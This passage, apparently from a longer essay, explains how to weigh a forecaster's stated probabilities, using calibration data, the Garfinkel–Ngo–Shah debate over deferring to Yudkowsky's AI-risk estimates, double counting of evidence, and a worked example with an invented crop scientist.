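Forecasters also say how sure they are. Suppose a man is 99% sure of a new claim, and 70% of his past statements at that level came true. The obvious correction is to read his 99% as 70%, but this works only if the new claim looks about as likely to outsiders as the old ones did. If outsiders also thought most of his old near-certainties were fairly likely, his success with them is less impressive. The formula for the ratio allows for this:

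| Average chance outsiders gave his old near-certainties | Ratio | New claim, from a 2% start |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.3 | 4.5% |
| 20% | 9.3 | 16% |
| 2% | 114 | 70% |

The judge therefore needs to know how the old claims turned out and what outsiders thought of them. The top row is probably the most typical, since few people have made many claims that they were nearly certain of and everyone else thought almost impossible.

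Most people's stated probabilities need some correction for overconfidence. Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025) describes a study in which the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman collected 60,000 assessments from about 1,900 officials of NATO allies and partners. Friedman reports in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) that statements the officials gave a 90% chance were true 58% of the time. 96% of the officials would have scored better if they had made every judgement with less certainty. He cautions that the study measured their intuitions, not the judgements they make in their jobs.

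A reader can also use these results to estimate a correction for a probability that the forecaster has seldom used. One method is to multiply the logarithm of the odds by a constant. Correcting 90% to 58% multiplies it by about 0.15, and the same factor turns 99% into 66%.

Even this large study collected only about 32 assessments per official, spread over all levels of confidence. A public forecaster may have made fewer than ten near-certain predictions that anyone can check. If seven out of ten came true, the forecaster's long-run success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 89%. Measuring it to within ten percentage points would take about 80 predictions.

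A short record can still show that a forecaster is not right 99% of the time. Suppose the true rate is either 99% or 70%. A single miss favours 70% by 30 to 1, while a hit favours 99% by only 1.4 to 1, so it takes about ten hits to offset one miss.

One way to handle short records is to take the predictions each forecaster called nearly certain and add ten imaginary ones, seven of them correct. A forecaster who got four out of four right would then score 11 out of 14, or 79%, and one who got 40 out of 40 right would score 94%. The imaginary predictions reflect how accurate the judge would expect an unknown forecaster to be, and they matter less as the real record grows.

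The judge should also find out what the stated number means. Some people give the probability that their own arguments imply, while others first adjust it because clever people disagree with them. Richard Ngo pointed out in the comments on Ben Garfinkel's post that the first group will look less well calibrated, even if they understand the subject better. In the same discussion, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used a second-hand figure of 99.99% (odds of 9,999 to 1) for Eliezer Yudkowsky's probability of doom. Another participant thought such figures left out "miracles", meaning the possibility that Yudkowsky was too pessimistic, and guessed that his overall figure was about 95% (19 to 1).

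### The exchange between Garfinkel, Ngo and Shah

Garfinkel, Ngo and Shah all thought Yudkowsky was overconfident. They disagreed about what someone deferring to him should do about it.

In *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel accepted that there were good reasons to give Yudkowsky's probabilities extra weight, since Yudkowsky had developed many of the arguments and had probably thought about them longer than anyone. But Garfinkel believed that Yudkowsky's mixed track record at least cancelled out these reasons. He thought it would be better, though still far from ideal, to rely on the average view of smart people who had studied the subject. He warned that this average might be too high, because selection effects could leave the group with too many worried people.

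Ngo called the conclusion "transparently false". He argued that most people without embarrassing misses have never made a big claim, and that anyone working in a new field has to accept a mixed record. He also thought that deference mainly helps people choose which ideas to take seriously, so exact probabilities matter less.

Garfinkel replied that whether Yudkowsky is unusually original is a separate question from whether his probabilities deserve unusual weight. He later used the COVID-19 lab-leak theory as an example, arguing that the first person to take it seriously isn't necessarily the best judge today of whether it is true. Pioneers may be attached to their ideas, and some were early only because they needed less evidence than others. Garfinkel would still defer somewhat more to a pioneer, all else being equal.

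Shah objected that Ngo was thinking like a researcher, and that people who have to make decisions now need specific probabilities. He gave the example of a funder deciding whether to move money from preventing engineered pandemics to AI safety. If AI is 99.99% likely to kill everyone anyway, preventing extinction by a pandemic matters in only one world in 10,000. If the chance is below 50%, pandemic work keeps more than half its value.

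Ngo answered with a calculation about another of Shah's examples, an organisation devoted to solving Yudkowsky's health problems so that he could work more. Ngo assumed that its value depends mainly on whether a few of Yudkowsky's key claims are right. He supposed that Yudkowsky gives this a 90% chance, and that he and all other AI safety researchers give it 10%. He then compared two rules:

- **No special weight for Yudkowsky:** the chance is about 0.1.
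- **Correct, then defer:** treat Yudkowsky as twice as confident as he should be, which halves his 90%, and give the result 30% of the weight. The chance is 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.205.

The organisation looks about twice as valuable under the second rule. Ngo considered that a small difference for a decision with so many other uncertainties.

The figure of 0.1 gives Yudkowsky no weight. If his uncorrected 90% counted as one of twenty equally weighted opinions, the chance would be 0.14, and the rules would differ by a factor of only 1.5. If his uncorrected 90% kept its 30% weight, the chance would be 0.34. So in this example the correction matters nearly as much as the choice of rule.

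Shah called this a "crazy way" to work out cost-effectiveness. Suppose, he said, that two people disagree about a charity that treats children for worms. If one thinks there is a 70% chance that the charity's supporters are right and the other thinks 50%, Ngo's method makes the charity 1.4 times as valuable to the first as to the second. But the method ignores how much good the treatment does compared with other uses of the money, and that could differ by a factor of hundreds. The same applies to the organisation. Shah guessed that Yudkowsky would consider it about 1,000 times as important as all other work on AI safety, while Shah himself would say a tenth or a hundredth. Ngo doubted that Yudkowsky had ever claimed so much.

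Three weeks later, Ngo set out a general theory in *Making decisions using multiple worldviews* (2022). He argues against averaging different people's probabilities question by question, because the parts of a person's view belong together. Suppose one adviser thinks you have a 90% chance of getting into a university but only a 10% chance of liking it, while another thinks the reverse. Each gives you a 9% chance of getting in and liking it. If you average their answers to each question, you get 50% for each, and so a 25% chance of both. Neither adviser would recommend applying, but the averages make it look fairly promising.

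Ngo would instead work out which actions follow from each worldview and give each worldview a share of the budget, or of the votes in an imaginary parliament. Each worldview would then determine the decisions that matter most under it. Its share should depend on how good the advice based on it has been. In judging this, Ngo values original predictions that were in the right direction more than precisely calibrated ones. He admits that advice is harder to score than predictions.

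A reader commenting on Ngo's *Making decisions using multiple worldviews* thought its approach was "totally the wrong direction". The reader argued that most worldviews make strong claims about only a few things, so it is better to examine them to find where they conflict, and to accept not knowing which is wrong until that point is found. Ngo agreed that this works better for anyone who has the time.

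Shah found the budget-sharing rule reasonable but pointed out that the weights still matter. If someone cuts Yudkowsky's weight from 50% to 30%, a fifth of the budget goes elsewhere. Shah also thought that past advice is so hard to evaluate that people would have to rely partly on past beliefs, which Garfinkel examined.

Ngo is right about what to read and investigate, since a person with many misses may still have the most important idea. Garfinkel and Shah are more helpful to a judge who needs a probability for one claim, because that judge has to decide how much weight to give the forecaster's view. But Garfinkel later conceded that his post did little to weigh Yudkowsky's record against his expertise, and that he should have either defended his conclusion about deference or dropped it. Ngo's idea of correcting for the forecaster's overconfidence before deferring is also sound, though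 he assumed the factor of two rather than measuring it.

The weights in this exchange can be converted into likelihood ratios. If a judge starts at 2% and gives 10% of the weight to a forecaster whose corrected figure is 70%, the judge moves to 8.8%, as a likelihood ratio of about 4.7 would also imply.

### Counting the same evidence twice

A famous forecaster may already have influenced the starting probability. Suppose a claim deserved a probability of 1% before he spoke, and his support should triple the odds, raising it to about 3%. If the judge starts from a market price that has already risen to 3% because traders respect him, tripling the odds again counts his opinion twice and gives about 8%. The judge can avoid this by starting from a base rate, or from a forecast made before he took up the subject.

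A judge can make the same mistake with his arguments. Suppose the judge gives his word alone a ratio of 3, then reads his arguments and gives them a ratio of 4. Multiplying the two gives 12, which raises the probability of a claim from 2% to 20%. But his word was valuable mainly as a sign that he had good arguments. If the judge has understood and checked them all, only the 4 should count, which gives 8%. Most outsiders can check only some of the arguments, so they should use a figure between 4 and 12.

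Yudkowsky explains in *Argument Screens Off Authority* that if one piece of evidence would make a claim 90% likely and another would make it 9% likely, we can't calculate from those figures alone how likely the claim is given both, because the pieces may not be independent.

The forecaster's supporters are the third source of double counting. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. If X stands for the guru's belief in a claim and Y for a follower's, the ratio for both beliefs is

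P(X if true) / P(X if false) × P(Y given X, if true) / P(Y given X, if false)

A blind follower believes the claim whenever the guru does, so the second fraction is 1 and his agreement adds no evidence. Goldman points out that this can be true even if the follower isn't completely blind. A follower who agrees with the guru 40% of the time also adds nothing if he is just as likely to agree when the guru is wrong as when the guru is right. His agreement counts only if he might have caught a mistake, by running his own experiment or looking for objections himself.

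The philosopher David Coady replied in *When experts disagree* (2006) that this principle isn't true in general, and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. For example, followers may be good at choosing whom to follow. If several sensible people picked the same forecaster after comparing him with his rivals, their choice is some evidence that he is reliable. But a judge who has already studied his record should give their choice little extra weight, since his followers probably relied on much the same record.

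Goldman's formula also explains how a layperson can reasonably side with a minority. Suppose ten experts reject a claim, but nine of them follow the tenth, whose opinion counts 3 to 1 against it. Three others accept the claim after separate investigations, each counting 2 to 1 in its favour. Multiplied together, those three count 8 to 1 for the claim, so the combined expert opinion favours it by 8 to 3. More often the majority are at least partly independent of one another, and a lone dissenter then needs very strong evidence.

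One of Garfinkel's readers said that critics of Yudkowsky overlook Nate Soares, who ran Yudkowsky's institute, joined the field much later, and reached a similar probability of doom. Another reader answered that Soares's agreement was little independent evidence, because someone who disagreed would probably not have become the institute's director. The first reader replied that the job was irrelevant, since Soares had years of research and a detailed view of his own. Soares's research gives his opinion some weight, but the selection effect makes it weaker evidence than the same opinion from someone with no connection to Yudkowsky.

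It can be hard to tell whether people are deferring to a forecaster or persuaded by his arguments. In 2022 Yudkowsky published an essay saying that humanity was almost certainly doomed. Garfinkel took the strong reaction as a sign of deference, because the essay contained hardly any new arguments. A reader objected that Yudkowsky had already published hundreds of thousands of words of argument. It helps to ask supporters what convinced them and where they think the forecaster is wrong. A supporter who can't name any disagreement may still be right, but probably adds little to what the forecaster has already said.

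### A complete judgement of an invented forecaster

Edith, a crop scientist, says there is a 95% chance that a new fungus will cut the world's wheat harvest by at least a fifth in at least one of the next ten years. Most of her colleagues think this very unlikely. Someone judging her claim finds that between 1% and 4% of similar warnings have come true, depending on which warnings count as similar, and starts with a probability of 2%.

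Edith has made eight earlier claims that most specialists doubted, and she called each virtually certain. Outsiders gave them an average chance of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Two came true, which gives odds of 2 to 6, three times the outsiders' odds. A third came true a year late. If the judge counts it, the ratio rises from 3 to 5.4.

The judge doesn't need to reduce this ratio for overconfidence, because it is based on how her claims turned out, not her stated confidence. But all eight claims were about a single region in the following season, while the new claim is about the whole world over ten years. The judge therefore lowers the ratio from 3 to 2.

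Three other scientists support her. Two of them cite only her report, so their support adds no new evidence. The third, Frank, ran his own field trials, and the judge gives his support a ratio of 2.

| Assumptions | Start | Ratio for Edith | Ratio for supporters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious: low start, Frank's trials ignored | 1% | 2 | 1 | 2% |
| Middle | 2% | 2 | 2 | 8% |
| Generous: high start, late hit counted, record carries over fully | 4% | 5.4 | 2 | 31% |
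| Mistaken: each supporter counted as another Edith | 2% | 3 | 27 | 62% |

None of the results is close to Edith's 95%. The judge's two largest sources of uncertainty are the base rate and the small number of Edith's earlier claims, and more careful arithmetic will not remove either.

Suppose a government can spend $50 million on a seed reserve that would save $1 billion if Edith is right. The reserve is worth buying if the chance that she is right is above 5%. If the judge gives the middle answer half the weight and the cautious and generous answers a quarter each, the average is 12%, and the government should buy the reserve. If the judge instead thinks the cautious assumptions are 80% likely to be right, the middle ones 15% and the generous ones 5%, the average is about 4%, which is too low to justify buying it.

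If the decision can wait, the judge can ask Edith what she would expect to see first if her claim is true. Suppose the fungus has a 90% chance of reaching South America within two years if the claim is true, and a 20% chance if it is false. If the fungus arrives, the cautious, middle and generous answers rise to 8%, 27% and 67%, and the reserve is worth buying on any of the three. If it doesn't arrive, the cautious and middle answers fall to 1% or less, and the generous one falls to just over 5%.
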